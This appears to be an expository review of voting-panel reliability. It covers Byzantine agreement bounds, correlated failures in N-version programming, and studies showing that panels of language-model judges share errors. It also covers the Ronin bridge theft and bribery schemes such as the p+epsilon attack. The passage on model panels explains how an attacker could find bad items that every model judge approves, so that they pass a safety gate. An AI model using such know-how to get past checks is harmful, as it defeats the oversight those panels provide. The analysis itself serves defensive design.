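3. P starts with no and R with yes, and the network delays all messages between them. Q is compromised. It behaves towards P as in situation 1 and towards R as in situation 2, so P decides no and R decides yes.

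Q signs two contradictory sets of messages with its own signatures, so it does not need to forge anything. P and R would discover the contradiction if they could compare the messages, but the delay prevents this until both have decided.

The figure of 3*f* + 1 also follows from counting. Since *f* members may never answer, a member can wait for only *n* − *f* votes before it decides. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If *n* is greater than 3*f*, this overlap is larger than *f*, so it includes an honest member, who will not support different decisions in the two groups. With four members and one fault, any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of them honest. With three members, two groups of two may share only the faulty member. If faulty members can crash but never lie, an overlap of one is enough, which gives 2*f* + 1.

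Dwork and colleagues designed their procedures so that late messages never cause honest members to reach different decisions. Once messages start arriving on time, all honest members decide within a limited number of rounds. An attacker who can only delay messages can therefore do no more than keep the panel from deciding while the delays last.

### Panels with both silent and lying members

The bound of 3*f* + 1 treats a crashed member as though it might lie. A panel with two liars and three silent members has five faults, so it would need 16 members. Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, reduced this number by separating three kinds of fault. In their model, *a* members may tell different lies to different recipients, *s* members tell everyone the same lie, and *b* members have faults that every recipient can detect, such as sending nothing.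 They concluded that agreement requires

n > 2a + 2s + b + r,

where *r* is the number of rounds in which members relay what they heard, and must be at least *a*.

If no member equivocates, *a* and *r* can both be zero. With *c* liars and *d* silent members, the formula then becomes *n* > 2*c* + *d*, the same as with a trusted counter. If all the liars may equivocate, it becomes *n* ≥ 3*c* + *d* + 1. The overlap argument can also count silent members and liars separately. Under partial synchrony, a member can wait for at most *n* − *c* − *d* votes, and two groups of that size must share more than *c* members, which requires *n* ≥ 3*c* + 2*d* + 1. The table applies these bounds to the example of two liars and three silent members.

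| How the panel shares and counts votes | Members needed | If *c* = 2 and *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted counter | 2*c* + *d* + 1 | 8 |
| Signed votes, known maximum delay | 2*c* + *d* + 1 | 8 |
| Unsigned votes, known maximum delay | 3*c* + *d* + 1 | 10 |
| Partial synchrony, with or without signatures | 3*c* + 2*d* + 1 | 13 |
| Unsigned votes, known maximum delay, every fault treated as a possible lie | 3(*c* + *d*) + 1 | 16 |

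The panel of nine that succeeded with a trusted counter would therefore need ten members if they exchanged unsigned votes instead, and thirteen if messages could also be late.

Lincoln and Rushby found a flaw in Thambidurai and Park's own procedure while checking it with proof software. Suppose one member of a five-member panel is supposed to send its vote to the other four, but has failed and sends nothing. Three of the four recipients are honest and one is a liar. Each honest recipient notes an error and reports it to the others. The procedure discards all errors before it counts, including these truthful reports, so the only value left is the liar's. The liar sends a different value to each honest recipient, so they disagree, however many of them there are.

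The repair was to distinguish a member that sends nothing from a member that reports having received nothing, and to count the report as a vote. With six members and one relay round, the corrected procedure can tolerate one equivocating member and two silent ones, or five silent members and no liars. The original generals' procedure guarantees agreement on a panel of that size only if no more than one member is faulty. Lincoln and Rushby had earlier written a convincing proof of a different repair, but that repair was also wrong. Lamport and colleagues had warned in 1982 that informal reasoning is especially likely to go wrong in this field, so a new counting procedure probably needs a machine-checked proof before anyone relies on it.

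The bounds also depend on putting each fault in the right category. Lincoln and Rushby class a member as an equivocator, rather than as silent, if it fails halfway through a round or its messages reach only some of the others, because different recipients have received different things from it. An attacker who blocks some of an honest member's connections can therefore do more damage than one who blocks them all. Gascon and Tiwari (2014), in *A Synthesized Algorithm for Interactive Consistency*, found that the procedure from 1980 can also fail when faults are temporary, even if no member is malicious.

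### Honest members who disagree

These bounds guarantee a correct decision only when all the working, honest members have reached the correct verdict. It is reasonable to expect this of identical processors that run the same calculation on the same data, but not of evaluators who exercise judgement. Lamport and colleagues noted that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That may be true of a choice between two reasonable plans, but when a panel decides whether an item is safe, one decision is wrong even if the honest members are split.

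Dwork and colleagues require even less of the decision. If all members start with the same verdict, the panel must adopt it. If eight of nine honest members start with yes and one with no, the definition allows either decision, as long as everyone reaches the same one. To let the majority win, a panel has to agree on the whole list of votes and then count it. Under partial synchrony it cannot wait for every vote, so an attacker who controls the delays can influence which honest votes are left out.

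Honest mistakes also remove the guarantee in the original example. The counter is trusted, two members are compromised and three are disabled, so four honest votes arrive. If each is correct 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a panel with *k* = 3 attaches a true flag 94.8% of the time and a false one 34.4% of the time, because a single honest mistake adds a third vote to the attacker's two. With *k* = 4, the panel attaches a false flag only 5.2% of the time, but it attaches a true one only 65.6% of the time.

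The bound can allow for mistakes if there is a limit on how many occur at once. Suppose that at most *e* honest members are wrong about any item. A false flag can then receive *c* + *e* votes. A true one may receive only *n* − *c* − *d* − *e*, if the attacker silences members who would have voted correctly. The panel therefore needs

n ≥ 2c + d + 2e + 1.

An honest member who misjudges an item does as much harm on that item as a compromised one. A panel of nine with two compromised members and three disabled ones cannot tolerate even one honest mistake without a tenth member.

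## Errors and owners in common (1986 to 2026)

Allowing for *e* honest mistakes helps only if few members go wrong on the same item. But identical computers running the same program all go wrong together when the program has a fault. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Separate programmers write *N* versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's output as correct. The expected benefit depended on Condorcet's assumption that errors are independent.

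### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

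Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if they failed independently. The excess was largest where many versions failed at once.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
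|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | 0.001 |

Programmers who had never met wrote versions of a program that failed on some of the same inputs. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They also suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes more readily than common ones, which would leave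 the remaining mistakes more alike.

Voting still made the program more reliable. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions combined by voting, an improvement by a factor of about 18. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed about once in a million runs, an improvement by a factor of more than 600.

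### The dispute over N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the experiment as a test of the method. He argued that it measured a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the vote. His former students added that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the program was too small to allow much diversity.

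Knight and Leveson replied that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. The most recent had counted identical faults in the code, but faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still produce failures on the same input. They also argued that the UCLA specifications prescribed algorithms and intermediate results in such detail that they left the versions little room to differ. A study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supported them. It used 20 programs written at four universities, with a development process close to UCLA's. By Knight and Leveson's account, the programs' failures were not independent either, although voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

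Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a panel of programs gives a wrong result only if a majority make similar errors. If two of three versions fail in different ways, no majority forms and the system gives no answer. Knight and Leveson counted that as a failure, because the purpose of voting was to keep the system working. The appropriate definition depends on whether the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. A flight computer usually has no equally safe way to stop.

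Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence could greatly overstate the reliability of voting among versions, not that such voting was useless. The evidence supports them. The overstatement matters most where the required failure rate is extremely low, as in critical airliner systems, for which they cite a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low rates. The cost of writing several versions also kept the method rare outside safety-critical work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started experimenting with them again.

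### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

The correlation between two members' errors is 0 if knowing one member's mistakes doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err on the same items. A formula from survey statistics calculates a panel's number of effective votes from its number of members, *n*, and the average correlation between their errors, *r*.

To derive it, score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *s*² be the variance of one member's score. The average score of *n* independent members has a variance of *s*²/*n*. If the members' errors are correlated, the variance is larger:

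s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

A smaller panel of independent members would have the same variance if its size were

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine members with an average correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent votes. Adding members at the same correlation raises the total toward 1/*r*, here about 2.3, but never above it.

This formula measures the variance of an average, so it does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote. Two panels of nine can have majorities that differ in accuracy even if every member of both is right on 70% of items and the average correlation in each is about 0.45. On the first panel, all nine members vote as if copying one member on 45% of items and judge the rest independently. Their majority is right 81% of the time. On the second panel, each member is right on 95% of the easy items, which make up 60% of the total, and on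 32.5% of the hard ones, which make up the other 40%. The majority gets almost every easy item right but only 13% of the hard ones, so it is right 65% of the time.

Both panels have about two effective votes, but a majority vote is more accurate than a single member on the first panel and less accurate on the second. A majority vote of nine independent members would be right 90% of the time. The second panel shows that members' errors can be correlated even when no member copies or consults anyone, because they find the same items hard.

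### Nine language models with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Kohli tested the panel on four datasets, three of them for language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. Each item in these three datasets already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, a model chooses the better of two answers to a request, and its choice is checked against a fixed answer key.

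Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The simulation allowed for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed on each item.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
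| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench has the fewest effective votes and the highest accuracy, so the number of effective votes is a poor guide to how often a panel is right. It is more useful for deciding whether to add members. On MNLI, an average group of five models was worth 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added only 0.22. For six of the nine models, removing just that one made the majority slightly more accurate.

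The best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset. That model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The comparison favours the single model, because nobody can identify the best one without an answer key, and a panel protects against choosing a poor model even if it rarely beats the best.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. On MNLI, pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs. The most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, compared with 2.18 for the full panel. When the models were asked to reason step by step before voting, the full panel was worth only 1.94 votes.

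Other ways of combining the votes recovered little of the loss. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the gap to independent voting, but lowered it on MNLI. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy gained at most 0.2 percentage points, even though it used the answer key. Weights based on the correlations recovered a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

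Some of the errors on the language-inference datasets may not be real errors. All nine models missed the most common human label on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 36 of those were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the models' errors were even more correlated on RewardBench, where the answers are fixed. Kohli also describes the findings as a snapshot of particular models, so newer models may be either more or less alike.

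Changing the threshold *k* cannot correct a mistake that every member makes. On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. Kohli calculates that independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. If a panel of this kind controlled a gate, an attacker could look for bad items that all nine models approve, without corrupting any model. For such an item, *e* would equal *n* in the bound that allows for *e* honest mistakes, and no panel is large enough to satisfy that bound.

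### When agreement means different things

A single average correlation also hides whether members agree more on good items than on bad ones. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, showed that this difference can mislead a majority vote and that a different counting rule can exploit it. Their method uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. Here the "atoms" are the judges. Each has its own tendency to vote 1 rather than 0, and each pair has a coupling that makes the two more or less likely to vote 1 together. Both can depend on the item's true label. The logarithm of the odds that the true label is 1 is then

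b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

J is each judge's vote, 0 or 1. The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second adjusts the total for each pair of judges who both vote 1. A weighted vote is the best rule if the couplings are the same for both true labels, because every bⱼₖ is then zero. If the couplings differ, no set of individual weights can fully replace the second sum.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, in which the second and third tend to agree when the true label is 0 and to disagree when it is 1. If the first judge votes 0 and the other two vote 1, the majority favours 1, but the correct inference is 0 because their agreement is a sign that the label is 0.

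This can happen even if every judge is right 60% of the time, as the following invented figures show. In this example, 1 means that an item is sound, half of all items are sound, and the first judge errs independently of the others.

| Votes of the second and third judges | Sound items | Unsound items |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 20% | 40% |
| One approves, one rejects | 80% | 0% |
| Both reject | 0% | 60% |

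If the first judge rejects an item and the other two approve it, the chance of those votes is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for a sound item and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for an unsound one. The item therefore has a 75% chance of being unsound. If we assumed the judges were independent, we would instead calculate a 60% chance that it is sound. Over all items, the majority is right 64% of the time. Accepting an item only when the second and third judges disagree gives the right result 90% of the time.

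That rule is also easier to attack. An attacker who controls the third judge and sees the second judge's vote before voting can pass every unsound item by always voting the opposite way. Under majority voting, an attacker who controls the third judge can pass only 64% of them. A rule based on patterns of agreement depends on the members continuing to behave as they did when those patterns were measured.

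A larger panel does not necessarily solve the problem. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a case in which every judge is right more often than not. When the true label is 1, nearly all the judges vote the same way, usually for 1 but with some fixed probability for 0. When the true label is 0, most vote for 0, but by a smaller margin. A method that assumes the judges err independently treats a near-unanimous vote for 0 as overwhelming evidence for 0, and it keeps making this mistake however large the panel is. A method that looks at the size of the majority, whichever side it favours, becomes almost always right as the panel grows.

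In the experiments, ten language models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The method learned the couplings from the votes, without an answer key.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Same couplings for both labels | Different couplings for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
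| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Modelling the dependence between judges improved on a weighted majority by about six to ten percentage points. Most of that gain came from including couplings between judges. Letting these couplings differ by true label added little more than one point on two tasks and nothing on the third. Such differences can provably defeat a majority vote, but these results suggest they were a smaller problem for real models than dependence in general.

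Balasubramanian and colleagues found much larger gains than Kohli did. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Kohli tested methods that estimate or weight each member's reliability without accounting for particular pairs voting together. His results therefore do not show that every counting rule must fail on correlated votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their method mainly with majority voting, so their gains do not show that a panel of ten is better than its best member. Their method also requires many estimates, because ten judges form 45 pairs and each pair needs a separate coupling for each true label.

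The two studies differ less about model families. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that models from the same provider are always more strongly coupled than models from different providers, but in their figures for the summary task, the two DeepSeek models were less strongly coupled than the average for models from different providers. On relevance, the difference between providers was small, much as in Kohli's results.

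### One owner with several votes

Members can also fail together when someone gains control of several of them. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom all the judges voted to convict. If someone may have captured the court, a unanimous vote to convict can be a sign of capture rather than guilt. A panel of machines is vulnerable to capture when one organisation runs several of its members, as the March 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge showed.

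Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game, Axie Infinity. Its bridge let players move money between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Nine servers called validators held signing keys, and the bridge approved a deposit or withdrawal when five of them signed. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, its first announcement of a theft from the bridge, Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, ran another.

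The attacker obtained the fifth signature through an old permission. In November 2021, the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Ronin's later account, *Back to Building*, describes how the attacker used an employee's access to get into Sky Mavis's systems and reach its four validators. The attacker then used the server that handled free transactions to obtain Axie DAO's signature.

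The attacker's five signatures were all valid, so the counting rule worked as designed when it allowed the withdrawals. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the attacker took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The total was worth about $600 million. Fortune (2022) reported that nobody noticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw funds.

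The trusted-counter bound requires 2*c* + 1 members when none are disabled, so Ronin's nine validators could tolerate an attacker who controlled at most four. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and five was the only threshold that would both prevent theft and let the bridge keep working without those four. Once Sky Mavis also had permission to sign for Axie DAO, breaking into Sky Mavis gave an attacker five votes. The threshold then had to be at least six to prevent theft and at most four to keep the bridge working without those five votes, so no threshold could do both.

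Measuring correlations in past votes would not have revealed this weakness. If all nine validators had always processed withdrawals correctly, there would have been no errors to compare. Common ownership shows up in the votes only when an attacker exploits it, so finding it earlier requires checking who holds each key, who else can sign with it and which old permissions still work.

After the theft, Sky Mavis said that it would require eight of the nine signatures, according to Fortune. That rule would have stopped an attacker with five, but all deposits and withdrawals would have halted whenever two validators were offline. An outage at Sky Mavis, which ran four, would have been enough. The company also planned to add validators. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reported a goal of 100, and Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge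 With Enhanced Security* reported a pledge of 21 as the bridge prepared to reopen. More validators make theft harder only if an attacker gets a smaller share of the votes from one break-in. If a panel of 21 needs 11 signatures and a single company can produce all 11, an attacker still needs to break into only that company.

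## Members who vote strategically or are paid (1992 to 2026)

The Ronin attacker got five votes by stealing keys, but people can also change a panel's decision without stealing anything. Whoever runs the vote can choose who takes part. Members may vote against their own evidence because they expect this to produce a better result, and an outsider can pay them to do so.

### Choosing who votes

In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987; journal version 1992) studied how an official who runs an election could fix the result by adding or removing voters. In their formal model, the official knows how everyone will vote, everyone votes sincerely, and the official may remove at most *K* voters. They worked out how much computation it takes to decide whom to remove.

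When there are two options and a majority of votes cast decides, the official can work out how many members to remove by subtraction. If the favoured option is *m* votes behind, removing any *m* + 1 of its opponents makes it win, because each vote counts the same whoever else stays. On a panel of nine, an option losing by three votes to six wins by three to two once four opponents are removed. Changing votes takes fewer people, because each change moves the margin by two. If two opponents switch sides, the option wins by five to four.

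If a rule requires a majority of all nine members, silencing opponents doesn't help an attacker, because a proposal still needs five votes. Removing four opponents from the membership list lowers the requirement to three. A panel that counts all its members therefore also has to control who can change the list.

Choosing which voters to remove can be much harder when there are three or more candidates. Under Condorcet voting, the winner is the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, and one voter affects many of these contests at once. In the proof by Bartholdi and colleagues, the official's candidate is tied with each of *m* rivals, and the most useful voters to remove each prefer three of the rivals to the official's candidate. If the official can remove only *m*/3 voters, each rival must be preferred by exactly one of the voters removed. Nobody knows a reliably fast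 way to find such a set of voters in a large electorate.

This difficulty does not protect a small panel. A computer can instantly try all 512 possible sets of members to remove from a panel of nine. Bartholdi and colleagues caution that their measure describes the worst cases in large elections, not typical ones.

### Why an honest member may vote against the evidence

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members vote for the verdict their own evidence supports. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) and *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examined when a rational member would do this, as *When Consensus Acquits* recounts. A member who cares about the decision should choose the vote that would be best if it were pivotal, meaning that it decided the outcome. A vote is pivotal only if the other members voted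 in a particular way, and their votes are also evidence about the right verdict.

Suppose nine members are each right 70% of the time, 1% of items are bad, wrongly clearing an item does as much harm as wrongly blocking one, and a simple majority decides. If a member sees signs that an item is bad, their vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four, in which case the evidence from those eight cancels out. The member's own observation then raises the odds that the item is bad from 1:99 to about 1:42. The member should therefore vote to clear it, and if all nine reason this way, the panel never blocks anything.

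A better threshold removes this problem. In the earlier example, panel members flag 70% of bad items and 5% of good ones, and the best threshold is four flags when 1% of items are bad. A pivotal member can then infer that exactly three others have flagged the item. With a fourth flag, the item is slightly more likely than not to be bad, while with only three, the odds that it is bad are about 1 to 37. Members who want the right decision should therefore report what they saw. If the threshold were two flags, a pivotal member who saw a problem would be adding only the second flag. The odds that the item is bad would still be about 1 to 1,600, so the member would do better to stay silent.

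Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied the same reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Twelve jurors, for example, might each receive evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror wants to convict only if the defendant is at least 90% likely to be guilty. If the other jurors vote according to their evidence, a juror who saw signs of innocence can change the verdict only if all eleven others saw signs of guilt. Given all twelve jurors' evidence, the odds of guilt would then be about a million to one, so this juror votes to convict too.

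The jurors cannot all vote to convict regardless of their evidence, because eleven such votes would reveal nothing. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy, those who saw signs of guilt always vote to convict. Those who saw signs of innocence do so with probability *s*, which satisfies

[(0.8 + 0.2s)/(0.2 + 0.8s)]¹¹ = 4 × 9.

The fraction compares how often a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with how often they vote to convict an innocent one. The 4 offsets the juror's own evidence of innocence, and the 9 is the odds at 90% certainty. The solution is *s* = 0.58, so jurors who saw signs of innocence vote to convict more often than not.

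| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all jurors vote by their own evidence | 0.0000004% | 93.1% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| Seven of twelve votes to convict | 0.39% | 1.9% |

With a threshold of seven, jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence, because seven signs of guilt against five of innocence make guilt 94% likely, while six against six make it only 50% likely. When jurors vote strategically, requiring unanimity convicts more innocent defendants and acquits more guilty ones than a threshold of seven does. Adding jurors does not help, because as a unanimous jury grows, the share of innocent defendants it convicts approaches 0.84% and the share of guilty defendants it acquits approaches 69.7%.

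A gate that requires every member's approval can have the same problem. A member with doubts may approve anyway, reasoning that an objection would matter only if everyone else had found the item sound. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a higher threshold makes false passes rarer, but this holds only if members do not change how they vote when the threshold changes.

### Deliberation and experiments

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that jurors talk before they vote. If they take a straw poll and answer it honestly, they all learn how the evidence divides, so a juror learns nothing more from being pivotal. In the example, the whole jury would vote to convict whenever at least seven had seen signs of guilt, so unanimity would produce the same verdicts as a threshold of seven.

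Jurors have reason to answer honestly only if they require similar levels of certainty to convict. A juror who would convict at 50% certainty could falsely claim to have seen signs of guilt, making an even split look like seven to five. According to *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as much as some people had thought. Panel members who judge separately to keep their errors independent cannot deliberate.

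In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory. They put people in groups of three or six, required either a majority or a unanimous vote to "convict", and let some groups deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted to "convict" although their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

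Contrary to the prediction, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, perhaps because people do not follow the equilibrium exactly and a single stray vote to acquit prevents a unanimous conviction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that individuals vote strategically than that unanimity increases wrongful convictions. It also means that a member's vote to approve under a unanimity rule does not reliably show what that member believed.

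### Bribes that cost almost nothing

A briber can exploit the fact that most votes are not pivotal. Suppose each of nine members would lose $10,000 if a bad item passed. A briber who buys five votes at a fixed price may have to pay each seller more than $10,000, because each of the five votes will be pivotal if the other four members vote against the item.

Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that an outsider who can pay more for pivotal votes than for others can control a committee at almost no cost. In the example, each of nine members loses $10,000 if the proposal passes. The briber promises each member $10,001 for a yes vote that is pivotal and $1 for one that isn't. Whatever the others do, a member is a dollar better off voting yes. All nine therefore vote yes, and no vote is pivotal. The briber pays $9 in total, and the members together lose $90,000.

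The scheme costs more if members care about their own votes as well as the result. If each member values the harm to their reputation or self-respect from approving a bad item at $500, the briber must pay more than $500 for every vote bought, whether or not it is pivotal. Buying all nine votes then costs over $4,500. A personal stake in voting honestly can therefore protect a panel better than a much larger shared stake in the outcome.

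Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* found a similar weakness in blockchains that rely on miners, who compete to add entries to the shared record. An earlier estimate put the cost of bribing miners at no more than they would expect to lose if the attack succeeded. Newman showed that the cost can be lower if each miner's choice barely affects whether the attack succeeds. Small miners also bear little of the damage. Spreading votes among more owners can therefore make bribery cheaper, even though it makes theft like the one at Ronin harder.

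### The "p + epsilon" attack

Some panels pay members for voting with the majority, and a briber can exploit that payment to manipulate the vote. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described how in a blog post, *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack targets SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote on a fact and earn a reward if they side with the majority. Its designers hoped that voters would tell the truth because each would expect the others to do so.

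Suppose the reward is 1 and the true answer is A. The briber promises that if B loses, everyone who voted for B will get 1 + *e* from the briber, where *e* is a small amount. If B wins, the briber pays nothing.

| A member's vote | Most others vote A | Most others vote B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B, without the bribe | 0 | 1 |
| B, with the bribe | 1 + *e* | 1 |

Without the bribe, members earn more by voting with the others, but with it, voting B pays more in both columns. Even members who are sure the attack will fail still earn more by voting B, because the briber compensates them if it does. If all members follow this reasoning, B wins, the panel pays their rewards, and the briber owes nothing.

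In a LessWrong discussion of DanielVarga's *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015), a reader questioned whether voting B was really a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. On a panel of nine, voting B is better than voting A unless the other eight members split four to four, in which case either vote puts the member on the winning side and earns 1. A vote of five to four for A is therefore also an equilibrium. The four who vote B collect the bribe, and none of the five who vote A can gain by switching.

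A panel could try to arrange such a split, which would give the right answer and make the briber pay. But the five who vote A must accept less than the other four, and if one of the five switches, B wins and the four still voting A get nothing. Buterin considered a version in which members vote at random, with a slightly higher chance of choosing A, and found that each member would earn more by raising their own chance of voting B.

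The attack works only if members believe that the briber can and will pay, and if the briber can verify their votes. Buterin suggests that the briber can make the promise credible by locking the money in a blockchain contract that pays automatically, using a trusted escrow provider, or putting a reputation at stake. On a panel of nine, at most four members can vote B if B loses, so a fund of 4 × (1 + *e*) covers every possible claim.

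The attack can also fail if members value honesty enough. A member who values an honest vote at more than the reward of 1 will vote A even if everyone else votes B. The briber must then actually pay for that vote. Raising the reward for agreeing with the majority makes such members rarer, so it can make the attack easier. The briber can't exploit a flat fee in this way, but a flat fee doesn't reward careful work, a problem that also affects professional evaluators.

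Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin mining has the same pattern of payments. At the time, miners earned 25 bitcoins for working on the version of the record that won, so a briber could have promised 25.01 to miners who backed a fraudulent version if it lost. Bitcoin had nevertheless survived. He thought enough miners might be altruistic to make attackers unsure of success, but he did not consider this a sound basis for security.

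A successful bribe of this kind can produce a unanimous vote, which a panel would normally treat as its strongest evidence. Suppose half of all items are bad, nine members are each right 70% of the time when they vote honestly, and a briber gets all nine to approve 1% of items. An item with nine approvals is then bad 16.7% of the time, while one with eight approvals is bad only 0.3% of the time. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that, for this reason, a simple threshold is not the best rule when capture is possible. But a briber who knows that the panel distrusts unanimity can tell one member to object.

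### Secret ballots, deposits and appeals

A secret ballot prevents a briber from paying for individual votes, as long as members cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. Some voting systems, such as UMA's, keep votes secret only temporarily. UMA's token holders vote on disputed facts, and according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), they use a commit-reveal vote, in which each voter submits a sealed vote and opens it later. This stops voters from copying one another, but a contract that pays bribes can check the votes once they are open.

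Permanent secrecy prevents the panel from measuring each member's accuracy, weighting votes by it or confiscating the deposit of a member who lied, because nobody can link votes to members. Secrecy is also incomplete on a small panel, because a count of nine to none reveals how everyone voted.

Software for paying such bribes exists. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents contracts that pay Ethereum's validators, the members who vote on its record, to support a competing version of that record. Another contract pays validators to leave, which increases the attacker's share of the remaining votes. This is control by deleting voters, except that the attacker pays voters to leave instead of removing them.

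Deposits make the promised bribe larger. If members who vote with the minority lose a deposit of 10, the briber must promise more than 11 to anyone who votes B. On a panel of nine, the briber must then show a fund of at least 44, instead of 4. Buterin describes a version, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, where members risk more when the vote is closer. But the briber still pays nothing if the attack works. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) concludes more generally that such systems can resist attackers up to a certain size, but an attack costs nothing to someone large enough to succeed. Deposits also punish honest members who vote A after a bribed majority has voted B.

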